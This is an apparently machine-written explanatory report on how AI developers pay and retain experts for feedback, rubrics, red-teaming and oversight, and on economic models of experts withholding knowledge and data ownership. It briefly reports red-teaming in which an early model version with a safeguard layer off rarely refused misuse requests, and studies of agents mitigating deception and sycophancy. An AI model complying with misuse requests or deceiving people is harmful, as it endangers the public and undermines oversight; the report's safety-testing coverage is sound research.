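# Sustaining expert contributions to AI feedback and oversight when experts compete

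## What experts give AI developers and whom they compete with

Developers train large AI models in two broad stages, first on an enormous body of text and then with feedback on which of their answers are good or bad. Almost anyone can give such feedback on a recipe or a holiday plan, but only a specialist can give it on a differential diagnosis, a merger agreement or a problem in condensed matter physics. So OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to teach and check their models, often through intermediary firms.

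An expert contribution is a label, ranking, grading criterion, test result, flaw report or review that a specialist supplies to improve or check an AI system. Some contributions make the system more capable, and others serve oversight, which means checking the system's behavior closely enough to notice and correct its faults. Experts who contribute may be helping to build a competitor while also competing with one another for the work. Whether they start, work carefully and stay long enough to become good at it depends on what they could gain or lose.

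### What an expert hands over

The most familiar contribution is ranking a model's answers. A physician, for example, reads several answers to the same question and orders them by quality. The developer uses many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and so guides the main model's training. Data companies also sell other kinds of expert work, according to Contrary Research, an investor-run site that profiles start-ups. Experts write complete answers for the model to imitate. They also help build simulated workplaces, with a help desk's tickets or a bank's files, where an AI agent can practise a multi-step job and receive a score at the end.

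Specialists also write test problems, which can quickly become too easy for the best models. TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the result that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. This left almost no room for a better model to score higher, even on the day the set appeared.

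Red-teaming, the search for harmful or faulty behaviour before others find it, is closer to an inspection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the organisation's biosecurity testers got access to the model on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release. They found that an early version with one layer of protection off rarely refused the requests in one of their misuse tests, though versions with full safeguards refused throughout. They told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Other experts review what a model has produced, such as a research proposal or a discharge letter, and judge its quality.

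### The life of one rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or program uses to score a model's answer. Suppose a woman writes that her 71-year-old father has had pressure in his chest since breakfast, and asks whether to book an appointment. A cardiologist might write these criteria: tells her to call an ambulance now, plus 10 points; asks about breathlessness or sweating, plus 3; tells her to keep him sitting still, plus 2; suggests that it is probably indigestion, minus 8. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric item in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical test conversations, has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark for whether a given answer met the criterion.

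An answer's score is commonly the total points for the criteria it met, divided by the sum of all the positive points. An answer that only advises calling an ambulance gets 10/15, or 67%. One that also says the problem is probably indigestion gets 2/15, or 13%. Because the points reflect the cardiologist's judgment of what matters, other people can apply that judgment when they grade answers.

The grader who applies the cardiologist's list is often another language model. During training, the model under development writes many answers to the woman's question, the grading model scores each one against the list, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cardiologist may have spent an hour on the list, but the grading model can apply it a hundred thousand times, including to next year's model.

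Rubrics are also used to test models. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, each with its own rubric developed by physicians. The score is corrected for length, because the length of an answer can sway an automatic grader. OpenAI published results of this sort in the HealthBench section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. A developer would learn little from a score on cases it had trained on, so it needs experts for both training and test cases and has to keep the two sets separate. For the first version of its professional benchmark alone, Mercor, a large supplier of training data, worked with about 100 experts on 200 cases, which had 29 criteria each on average, or about 5,800 in total.

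*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's hand-written rubrics because physicians chose and weighted the points without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. It offers a program that generates rubrics from medical guidelines instead. This would save physicians a good deal of time, but they would still be needed, because physicians write the guidelines, and guidelines help least with patients their writers did not foresee.

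### Three kinds of competition

The cardiologist's most obvious competitor is the AI. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors are paid to help make "their jobs, and those of their colleagues, obsolete". The fee goes only to the cardiologist who wrote the rubric, but any fall in demand for cardiologists affects all of them.

Experts also compete with each other for work and for credit. According to Contrary Research, Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and had about 30,000 active experts that October. The ratio of roughly fifteen to one is only a loose indication of competition, since the dates differ and Mercor began as a general recruiting business. Candidates take a 20-minute video interview with an AI interviewer and may retake it up to three times. Credit is harder to get than work. Contractors must sign a confidentiality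 and intellectual property transfer agreement before they start, so a lawyer who writes an excellent rubric generally cannot show it to a future employer, whereas an academic who helps write a public benchmark can list it as a publication.

A different problem arises when an expert's employer or field has a stake in the result. Suppose the cardiologist works for a hospital group that sells its own diagnostic software. The group then benefits whenever the cardiologist gives another company's model a low rating, whether or not the rating is fair. Suspicion alone can end a business relationship. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, and Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google stopped doing business with Scale.

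One person can face all three at once, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, a higher fee makes up for some of what an expert loses to the AI, but it does not make a judge with a stake in the outcome more impartial.

### What the work pays

Mercor is the supplier with the best public figures. In October 2025, it was paying about 30,000 contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of $85 an hour, according to Contrary Research. In August 2026, The Star reported that it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Total pay more than doubled in ten months while the number of contractors barely changed, so they must have been working more hours or earning more per hour.

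The August total divided by the headcount is about $133 a day per contractor, or a little over an hour and a half of work at the older average rate. Either most contractors do this work on the side, or some work full days while many others wait for a project.

Hourly rates vary widely by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the rates recruiters were advertising in October 2026, as reported by Bloomberg. The table lists them alongside Mercor's reported pay.

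| Work | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to 120 | advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Best-paid specialists at Mercor | up to 200 | reported pay, around October 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Average Mercor expert | 85 | reported pay, October 2025 | Contrary Research |

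Advertised rates are what recruiters will offer the right candidate, and a rate quoted as "up to" some amount may be far above what most contractors earn. The average for actual work is lower than every advertised rate in the table, though that figure is a year older. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, a February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives, gives a still higher figure in its headline, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary pay. One contractor told the columnist that they would never again make as much money as they do now, which suggests that the pay is good but that the contractor has little confidence it will last.

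Data work for AI began with cheap, simple labelling, but a growing share of its workers are specialists. They now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

### Whether developers still need experts

Paying a lawyer $400 an hour makes sense only as long as a model cannot supply the same judgement for a few dollars, and on some tasks a model now can. Two studies from August 2026, both by researchers with ties to Anthropic, reached opposite conclusions.

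In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether AI models can tell a strong proposal for AI safety research from a weak one. No answer key exists for such a question, so they made one from experts' opinions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after the discussion, had scored at least two points apart, with a cap on how often any proposal could appear.

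Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched the key about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so Fable 5 only just beat chance, and no other model clearly did. Baig and colleagues found biases that partly explain the models' results. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions warned against it.

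Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on this task, although both were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The gap between experts and models is real but narrower than it looks. Before any discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is also close to chance. In the comments under *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked first. The models had no such discussion. They were also scored against the experts' preferences, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for it. The 53% is more useful than the gap to anyone who buys expert judgement, because it suggests that a specialist's quick first opinion on a hard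 question may be worth very little. An hour of argument with a colleague, plus an honest note of how sure each of them is, can make that opinion worth paying for.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on problems where a score can measure success. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeatedly proposing a training method, training the model for about half an hour and checking the score. For seven of the ten failures, 28 researchers averaging 2.5 years of experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting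 from a human idea did not help the agents.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring was also hard on anyone who could not iterate, because a method got zero overall if even one of a failure's several tests did not improve. Even so, the costs favored the agents, at about $4 an hour each in AI usage compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130, less than one hour of a researcher's time, though this excludes computing for the training runs.

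The two results are compatible because people chose the tests in the second study, and the agents then raised their scores. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that safety work in general divides the same way, with AI able to take over tasks that have a score to raise while people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science: the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts rated proposals without knowing which came from an AI. The AI's proposals fell furthest behind published human papers on chance of success and came closest on presentation. AI also falls short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2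 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks without a clear check, AI research can look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. If so, developers have a further reason to keep experts for oversight in particular, but they need them most where their work is hardest to judge. That makes payment harder to design as AI improves.

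### Some terms from economics, and the evidence from volunteers

Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they helped produce it. A published list of a medical chatbot's faults is a public good because it protects patients who have never heard of its authors, and competing developers can read it too. Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving the work to others, as a hospital does when it relies on the list and does no testing of its own. An expert who has an AI assistant write a review and then signs it is also free-riding.

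An externality is an effect of one person's choice on other people, for which that person neither pays nor is paid. It can be harmful, as when a radiologist sells a rubric that lowers what other radiologists can charge, or helpful, as when a tester finds a dangerous fault and strangers benefit. Crowding out occurs when an outside reward weakens a person's own motivation. A doctor who used to report a chatbot's errors out of concern for patients may stop once each report earns five dollars, because reporting now feels like badly paid work. Attrition is the loss of contributors over time, as when a physician quits after a second cancelled project and takes along everything learned on the first.

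Much of the best evidence on these problems comes from volunteers: Wikipedia editors, amateurs who classify galaxies for astronomers, programmers who maintain open-source software, and users who answer questions on sites such as Stack Overflow. These projects depend on skilled work that no manager can order, and they keep public records of who contributed what and when each person stopped. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of contributors for years, or give out an award at random and measure the effect. Confidentiality agreements rule out most such research on contractors at AI companies.

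Evidence about volunteers only partly applies to paid experts. A Wikipedia editor picks the subject, signs the edit in public and gives the result to everyone, while a contractor takes the task on offer, signs away the rights and improves a product that a company sells. An editor who loses interest stops editing, but a contractor who loses interest still has a reason to submit something, and it may be careless. Editors also don't usually expect the article to take over their jobs. Findings about volunteers should apply best to people who report flaws unpaid, and least well to a lawyer paid $400 an hour.

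## Why experts may hold back knowledge that could replace them

An expert who teaches an AI system well may have less bargaining power afterwards, and one way to avoid this is to withhold some knowledge. Withholding rarely looks like a refusal. For example, a contracts lawyer can write a correct rubric but leave out the one clause she learned to check only through twenty years of disputes, and few readers would notice the omission.

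*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), by three economists at Harvard and MIT, gives the fullest account of when workers benefit from withholding knowledge. It combines a mathematical model with a survey experiment, and is about employees whose employer records their calls, screens and messages and can train an AI on the recordings. Some of the differences between these employees and contractors on AI training platforms make the argument considerably weaker for contractors.

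### The model, step by step

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, which stand for the present and the future. In each period, the firm and every worker first bargain over pay, and the workers then decide how much of their knowledge to put into the job. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI on what the workers contributed.

The firm can't specify the knowledge it wants in a contract, because it doesn't know what its best people know until they use that knowledge. This seems realistic, since more than 80% of workers in the survey said they knew things about dealing with clients that went beyond their employer's documents and training materials. The firm also can't commit in the first period to pay or jobs in the second. If it could guarantee future pay, workers would have little reason to hold anything back.

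Without AI, experts don't have this reason to hold back. An expert who uses everything she knows this year takes the same knowledge into next year's pay talks. With AI, the firm keeps a copy of that knowledge. If the talks break down, it can run the AI in her place or give it to a novice. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which more than 5,000 customer-support workers received an AI assistant that had learned from the conversations of successful workers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

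An expert's pay in the second period is then

w₂ = γ · max(θ − α(k), 0)

Here θ (theta) is the expert's skill, measured as the value of what she produces when she uses everything she knows, and k is the contributions that all the workers made in the first period. From these contributions the firm gets an AI of quality α(k), measured as what the firm can produce with the AI and without her. The firm therefore gains θ − α(k) by reaching an agreement with her, and γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain she can bargain for. The "max" keeps her pay from falling below zero. Once the AI is as good as she is, the firm gains nothing by hiring her, so she has nothing to bargain with.

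Holding back lowers k, which makes the AI worse and raises her future pay. But hiding what she knows takes effort. She might have to keep useful messages off the company's systems, or write documentation that is vague but not obviously so.

### An example with two experts

Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same firm. Each has a skill of 100 and a bargaining share of 0.5. Each can contribute the full 100 or only 50, and holding back takes effort worth 5. Skill and effort are in thousands of dollars. The AI copies whoever contributed more and is 0.6 times as good. (Copying the best worker is one of several ways an AI might learn that Cullen and colleagues allow for.) Suppose also, for now, that first-period pay is fixed.

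If both contribute, the AI has a quality of 60, and each of them earns 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20 in the second period. If both hold back, the quality is 30 and each earns 35, or 30 after subtracting the cost of 5 for holding back. If Ana alone holds back, the AI learns from Ben and its quality stays at 60. She earns 20, as he does, but the cost of holding back leaves her with 15.

| Second-period pay, less the cost of holding back | Ben contributes 100 | Ben holds back to 50 |
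|---|---|---|
| Ana contributes 100 | 20 each | Ana 20, Ben 15 |
| Ana holds back to 50 | Ana 15, Ben 20 | 30 each |

If Ana and Ben both contribute, neither gains by holding back alone, and if both hold back, neither gains by contributing alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

Ana does better by holding back if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ben will too. Two colleagues who have lunch together could easily be that confident, but members of a large group could not, because one full contribution is enough to train the AI. With ten experts deciding independently, Ana would have to think each of the others about 89% likely to hold back, and with a hundred experts, about 99%.

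The result depends on how the AI learns. Suppose its quality is 0.6 times the average contribution instead of the best one. If Ana alone holds back, quality falls to 45 and she earns 22.5 after her costs instead of 20. She also does better by holding back if Ben does, so both will hold back. With ten experts, though, one person holding back lowers quality by only 3, which adds 1.5 to everyone's pay but costs that person 5. Nobody would hold back alone, although all ten would gain if they all did and first-period pay stayed fixed. Holding back is then a public good among the experts, and each would rather leave it to the others.

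Cullen and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They assume that workers' knowledge overlaps, so each contribution adds less to the AI when others have already contributed a lot. An expert then loses less by sharing what she knows when her colleagues share too, so one colleague who holds back can give the others a reason to do the same.

### What happens when the firm expects it

So far, holding back together has looked like a good deal for Ana and Ben only because their first-period pay was fixed. In the full model, the firm bargains over that pay before anyone starts work, and it will agree to a lower amount if it expects them to hold back.

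If the firm expects full contributions, each expert brings in 100 in the first period and, with equal bargaining strength, is paid 50. If the firm expects both experts to hold back, each brings in 50 at an effort cost of 5 to the expert. The firm and the expert split the remaining 45 equally, so the expert is paid 22.5 plus 5 for the effort, or 27.5. The table adds the two periods with equal weight.

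| | First-period pay | Cost of holding back | Second-period pay | Expert's total | Firm's total per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| AI, both contribute | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| AI, both hold back | 27.5 | 5 | 35 | 57.5 | 87.5 |

Holding back now leaves the experts with 57.5 instead of 70. They do it anyway because they agree on their first-period pay before choosing how much to contribute. If Ben is holding back, Ana can't raise that pay by being open and can only lower her future pay.

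The firm loses too. It makes 87.5 per expert, less than the 100 it would make without the AI. It would therefore profit from promising never to train an AI on its workers' knowledge, provided that Ana and Ben believed the promise. Cullen and colleagues also prove that in the extreme case where holding back costs nothing, every contribution improves the AI and the AI never overtakes any worker, everyone contributes nothing in the first period. The firm and all its workers then end up worse off than with no AI.

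The example somewhat understates AI's potential benefits. An AI worth 60 never beats a person worth 100, so it adds nothing to output and only moves money from the experts to the firm. A better AI could raise output enough to make up for some withholding. The withholding problem also depends on the firm owning the data, and Cullen and colleagues find that other ownership rules can restore full contribution.

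### What workers do when they find out

In the model, workers withhold their knowledge only if they know what the firm can do with it. Cullen and colleagues tested this by giving only some workers that information.

The strongest result comes from a March 2026 draft of their paper, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The 971 participants came from Prolific, where people answer surveys for money. A random half watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that left this out. All participants could then sell their past survey data for a $10 bonus. Of those told about the training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. This group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing rate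 of pay.

With about 485 people in each group, a gap of 16 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce. People who refused also gave up money, which makes the result more convincing than a statement of intent. Still, 59% of the informed group sold their data, and a quarter of the uninformed group refused for reasons unrelated to the video.

The September 2025 draft covers a wider range of questions and has weaker results. The researchers recruited 1,039 full-time US workers on Prolific and showed each of them one of two animated videos, about two minutes long, on AI at work. Only one of the videos covered how AI learns from workplace recordings. Workers who watched it learned the lesson at least partly. On three questions about what kind of data an AI needs, they averaged about 1.6 correct answers, compared with 1.0 for those who watched the other video.

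The participants then answered questions about their main job and about their survey work. The survey work is the better test, since companies are building AI systems to answer surveys in place of people. The researchers asked each person how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey used to build an AI model of their background and preferences. About half, again chosen at random, also saw a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high.

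| Outcome in the 2025 draft | Plain video | Video about recordings | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal across five kinds of sharing with the employer | 12.8% | 17.2% | Yes |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | Yes |
| Unwilling to record a demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% | No |
| Willing to let the researchers use today's answers for AI | 94.9% | 92.0% | Only at the 10% level |
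| Asking price without the reminder | $49.39 | $62.84 | No |
| Asking price with the reminder | $37.38 | $41.60 | No |

"Yes" in the table means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. Cullen and colleagues correctly describe the first row as a 35% increase in withholding, but that is a rise of 4.4 percentage points from a low base. They also asked whether people would work more slowly, do worse work or avoid official systems if their employer monitored them. The combined measure rose by almost a fifth, but that rise was not significant either.

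Reminding people that someone else could do the job lowered their asking price, whether or not they knew how AI learns. Averaged over both videos, the price fell from about $56 to about $39, and the margins of error in the draft imply that a drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The informed group asked for $13 more without the reminder and only $4 more with it, but neither increase is distinguishable from chance, and neither is the difference between them. The last two rows therefore don't show that competition stops workers from charging for what they know.

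The two drafts report very different refusal rates among uninformed groups. In 2025, only 5% refused to let the researchers use their answers for AI, while in 2026, 25% turned down $10 for their past data. The earlier request covered only a survey that the person had just finished, and the later offer of money may have made people wonder what their data was worth. The refusal rate seems to depend heavily on how people are asked.

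A smaller experiment, *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), varied who would receive the knowledge. In it, 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources worked through a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer demanding a discount above the limit they could approve. Software then extracted the reusable knowledge from their answers. Thirty of 31 people agreed to share it when it would go to other professionals, compared with 23 of 30 when it would go to AI systems.

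That difference is significant, though with so few people its true size could be anywhere from small to very large. The participants' explanations suggest that fear of replacement is only part of the reason. Five of the 30 people in the AI group raised that fear, compared with one of 31 in the human group. A more common worry in both groups was that someone would use their knowledge out of context. Helping others was also a weaker motive when the recipient was an AI. About half of the human group mentioned it, compared with about a quarter of the AI group. One participant said they liked giving advice to coworkers and trainees but hesitated to give it to AI tools. An employer who fully solved the pay problem might still lose some contributions for this reason.

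Some people in the AI group wanted to be able to withdraw their permission later. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that this is feasible while the knowledge is in a document that the AI looks up, but not once a developer has trained a model on it. Training spreads what one person taught the model across its internal numbers, leaving no separate piece to remove, and current methods for making models forget are unreliable. So an expert who is unsure about a future use can't contribute now and withdraw later, and the only protection certain to work is holding back at the start.

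Even that can put employees at a disadvantage. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that when people work through an AI assistant, keeping knowledge from the assistant may mean giving up the assistant. An analyst who won't correct its mistakes will keep getting them, while her colleagues get faster.

### Whether this applies to paid contractors

Contractors on AI training platforms already know what the video told the survey participants. The people who object most have presumably never applied, so a developer shouldn't expect refusals to rise by 16 points when contractors learn that they are training an AI. But contractors' information can be incomplete. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes a report on a contractor named Katya, who was not told whose AI she was training and so could not have judged whether it would compete with her next employer.

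Contractors also sell their knowledge directly, whereas the employees in the model give it away as a by-product of their work. This makes holding back harder, because a reviewer will send back work with an obvious omission, such as a cardiologist's rubric for chest pain that does not mention calling an ambulance. But a reviewer who could spot every omission would hardly need the cardiologist, so, as in the model, a contract cannot cover the subtlest knowledge.

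A bigger difference is that in the model, the firm that trains the AI also negotiates the expert's future pay. A cardiologist who works evenings for a training platform will negotiate her salary with a hospital, which can buy the finished AI whether or not she helped to build it. On a platform as large as Mercor, one person gains almost nothing by withholding knowledge, whether the AI copies the best contractor or averages over all of them. The exception is a field so narrow that only a few people could do the work, because each refusal would then make the AI worse.

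Many contractors have no job left to protect. Katya had moved from journalism into content marketing for stability, but AI then automated much of that work, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. She followed up an advertisement for copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. The extracts in Briefly say the idea of training the model depressed her, but she was short of money and needed somewhere to live. Futurism likewise describes Mercor as hiring job-seekers to train AI for the work they used to do. For someone in that position, the second-period pay in the formula is zero however good the AI becomes, so holding back could only cost them the fee.

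The contractors' own reasons are consistent with this. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* has interviews with four freelance journalists who took such work. Darius Osborne, in the United States, couldn't find an entry-level newsroom job and became a data labelling analyst for Meta. The steady income lets him freelance in his spare time, and he sees his AI experience as a fallback. Khaleda Khan, in Canada, had looked for work for four to five months before she joined xAI to correct its chatbot, Grok. Bisma Farooq, in India, had bills that her freelance work didn't cover.

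In Germany, Bettina Blass had been losing writing assignments, which she blamed on AI. She spent a year and a half teaching a start-up's editing tool how to structure a news story. She thought AI "won't go back in the bottle", so a journalist does better to learn early what it can do. The example implies much the same for a large group, where refusing hurts the person who refuses and does not change the AI. But this reasoning holds only for one person at a time. If every journalist accepts it, the AI gets all of their knowledge.

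All four took the job with misgivings. Osborne said he often thinks he is training his replacement, and Khan wondered the same while she was at xAI. The company did not renew her contract after six months, and she was competing with AI as a freelancer sooner than she had expected. In *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, Angelo (2026) recounts that Katie Williams, who rated videos for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job someday.

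Of the four journalists, only Farooq described walking away from the work. She did so because she found the tasks uncreative and the competition for them exhausting, and because her journalism usually paid better, not to protect what she knew. This evidence is weak because all four had accepted the work, so their accounts don't show why others turned it down. A contractor who was quietly leaving things out would also be unlikely to tell a reporter.

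Experts who still practise their profession have more to lose. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), which followed experts as they helped build AI systems, describes a consultant who was improving a simulator for training novices. The consultant felt the system threatened their job but was giving it "all my tips and tricks" anyway. Most of the experts in the study were confident that AI could not do all of their work. In terms of the formula, they expected α(k) to stay well below θ, so they had little reason to hide what they knew.

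In early 2025, about 65% of workers surveyed by Cullen and colleagues expected AI to handle at most the routine parts of their job within five years. That confidence may not last. As experts come to expect more of AI, those who still have a salary to protect will have more reason to hold back what they know. The risk to a developer is greatest with a practising specialist in a tiny field whose employer is likely to buy the finished system.

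## Deciding who owns the contributions and who bargains over them

Ana and Ben had reason to hold back because the firm kept whatever they revealed and could use it against them in the next pay talks. Those talks would change if someone else owned what they revealed. Cullen and colleagues compare four rules: the firm owns the records of its workers' expertise, nobody may train an AI on those records, each worker owns their own records, or the workers own the records jointly and bargain as a single union.

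### What each rule does to Ana's pay

The rules differ in what the firm has left if talks fail. As before, Ana and Ben each produce $100,000, and each gets half of what the firm gains by reaching a deal. One full contribution is still enough for an AI worth $60,000.

If the firm owns the data, Ana earns 20, as already worked out. A ban on the training returns her pay to 50, what she earns without AI.

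Individual ownership sounds as if it should help, because Ana can now take her data with her. But Ben's data alone still produces an AI worth 60. In Cullen and colleagues' formula, the firm's gain from a deal with Ana is

max(θ, α(everyone's data)) − α(everyone's data except Ana's) + what her data adds in other people's jobs

which comes to 100 − 60 + 0 = 40. She earns 20, exactly as if the firm owned everything. Her data is worth nothing at the margin because Ben's can replace it, and his is worth nothing because hers can.

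Under joint ownership, the firm would lose both experts and all their data if talks failed. The whole output of 200 is therefore at stake. The union gets half, and an equal split gives each expert 50.

The table adds a second case, in which the AI is 1.2 times as good as the best contributor, perhaps because it works faster than a person. All figures are per expert in the second period, assuming both contributed fully in the first.

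| Who controls the data | Expert's pay, AI worth 60 | Firm keeps, AI worth 60 | Expert's pay, AI worth 120 | Firm keeps, AI worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Nobody, because of a ban | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each expert | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| The experts jointly | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

With the weaker AI, joint ownership pays the experts no more than a ban would. Cullen and colleagues show that it pays more only if the AI outperforms at least one worker, because otherwise there is no extra output to share.

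Individual ownership solves the withholding problem. When Ana can take her data with her, hiding what she knows no longer improves her position and still costs her 5. She and Ben therefore contribute everything, and the firm gets their best work in the first period. But individual ownership leaves an externality, because each expert's sale lowers the other's pay.

Cullen and colleagues prove that when three or more equally skilled workers have fully interchangeable knowledge, individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than having no AI, even if the workers hold all the bargaining power. The result requires a third worker because a pair gets some compensation in the first period. If the firm had never employed Ana, Ben would be its only source of data and could earn 50 in the second period instead of 20. Employing her saves the firm that 30 on top of the 100 she produces, so her first-period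 pay is half of 130, or 65. Her total over both periods is 85, compared with 100 without AI. With a third expert, the firm can do without any one of them, so the extra first-period pay disappears and the total falls to 70.

Workers seem to prefer individual ownership even though it has this effect on them. Among survey participants who had watched the video about workplace recordings, about 70% liked owning and selling their own data, more than liked either joint ownership or a ban. The preference was not strong, though. Almost 10% would have accepted a pay cut of at least 10% to get individual ownership, compared with 8% for joint ownership and 6% for a ban, and most would have given up no pay. The policy descriptions that Cullen and colleagues quote also don't mention how one person's sale affects everyone else's pay.

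### When joint ownership stops working

The case for joint ownership assumes that the experts' knowledge overlaps and that they stay in the group. Suppose instead that only Ana's records are useful for training. If she refused to share them, the firm would have no AI, so she earns 50 by bargaining alone. Ben sold nothing but still faces an AI worth 60, and he earns 20. If the AI is worth 120, Ana earns 70 and Ben earns nothing, because her data raises output in his job as well as her own.

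In that case, Ana would earn only 60 in a union that splits its income equally. She would have a reason to leave, and without her the union would have nothing to bargain with. Cullen and colleagues recognise that large differences in the value of people's data could cause this kind of friction. A union could pay rare specialists more, but its members would first have to agree on who counts as one.

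Outsiders who know the same things are a bigger problem. Suppose the firm could hire contractors whose data would also give it an AI worth 60. If the whole union refused, the firm would then lose 80 instead of 200, not counting what the contractors charge. The union would get 40, and Ana and Ben would be back to 20 each. If the outsiders' AI were worth only 40, Ana and Ben would get 30 each.

Most paid training work resembles this case. A union of the cardiologists on one platform would have little power if the developer could find equally good cardiologists on another, so it would have to include most of the people willing to write the rubrics. American competition law is another obstacle, because independent contractors who jointly set their fees generally lack the exemption that protects employees' unions.

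The firm could also try to split the group by offering Ben 55 to sell his data separately. If he accepted, the firm would have its AI and could pay Ana 20, for a total of 75 instead of 100. Ben would gain 5 and Ana would lose 30. Cullen and colleagues rule out such offers by assuming that the workers bargain as a group.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes intermediaries that would negotiate with AI developers over uses, pay, limits and transparency on behalf of researchers, writers, artists and programmers. These intermediaries could be cooperatives, non-profits, companies or public bodies. An intermediary that held the rights itself could block the side deal with Ben, which a promise among colleagues could not. It would still need enough members that outsiders would be a poor substitute for them.

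### How payment for data can cost creators their customers

So far, the only price considered has been the expert's pay. Many creators also sell their work to the public through a company that trains an AI on it, and that company can change what customers buy. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace for images such as stock photographs. Customers can buy from either of two creators, one more skilled than the other, or ask an AI to make an image. Each creator's style suits some customers better than others, while an AI trained on both creators' work can match anyone's taste.

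The marketplace sets one price for the creators' images and another for the AI's. Creators receive a share of their own sales and have costs to cover. If they leave, they take their data with them. Luo and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, creators must allow training to sell on the site, and they earn nothing from the training. In the other, they may refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI's revenue equally.

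The next table applies their formulas to values from one of their illustrations, scaled to 1,000 customers and to dollars. The creators' share is 30%, and their incomes are shown before costs.

| | Before the AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's image | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | none sold | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
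| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Marketplace's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

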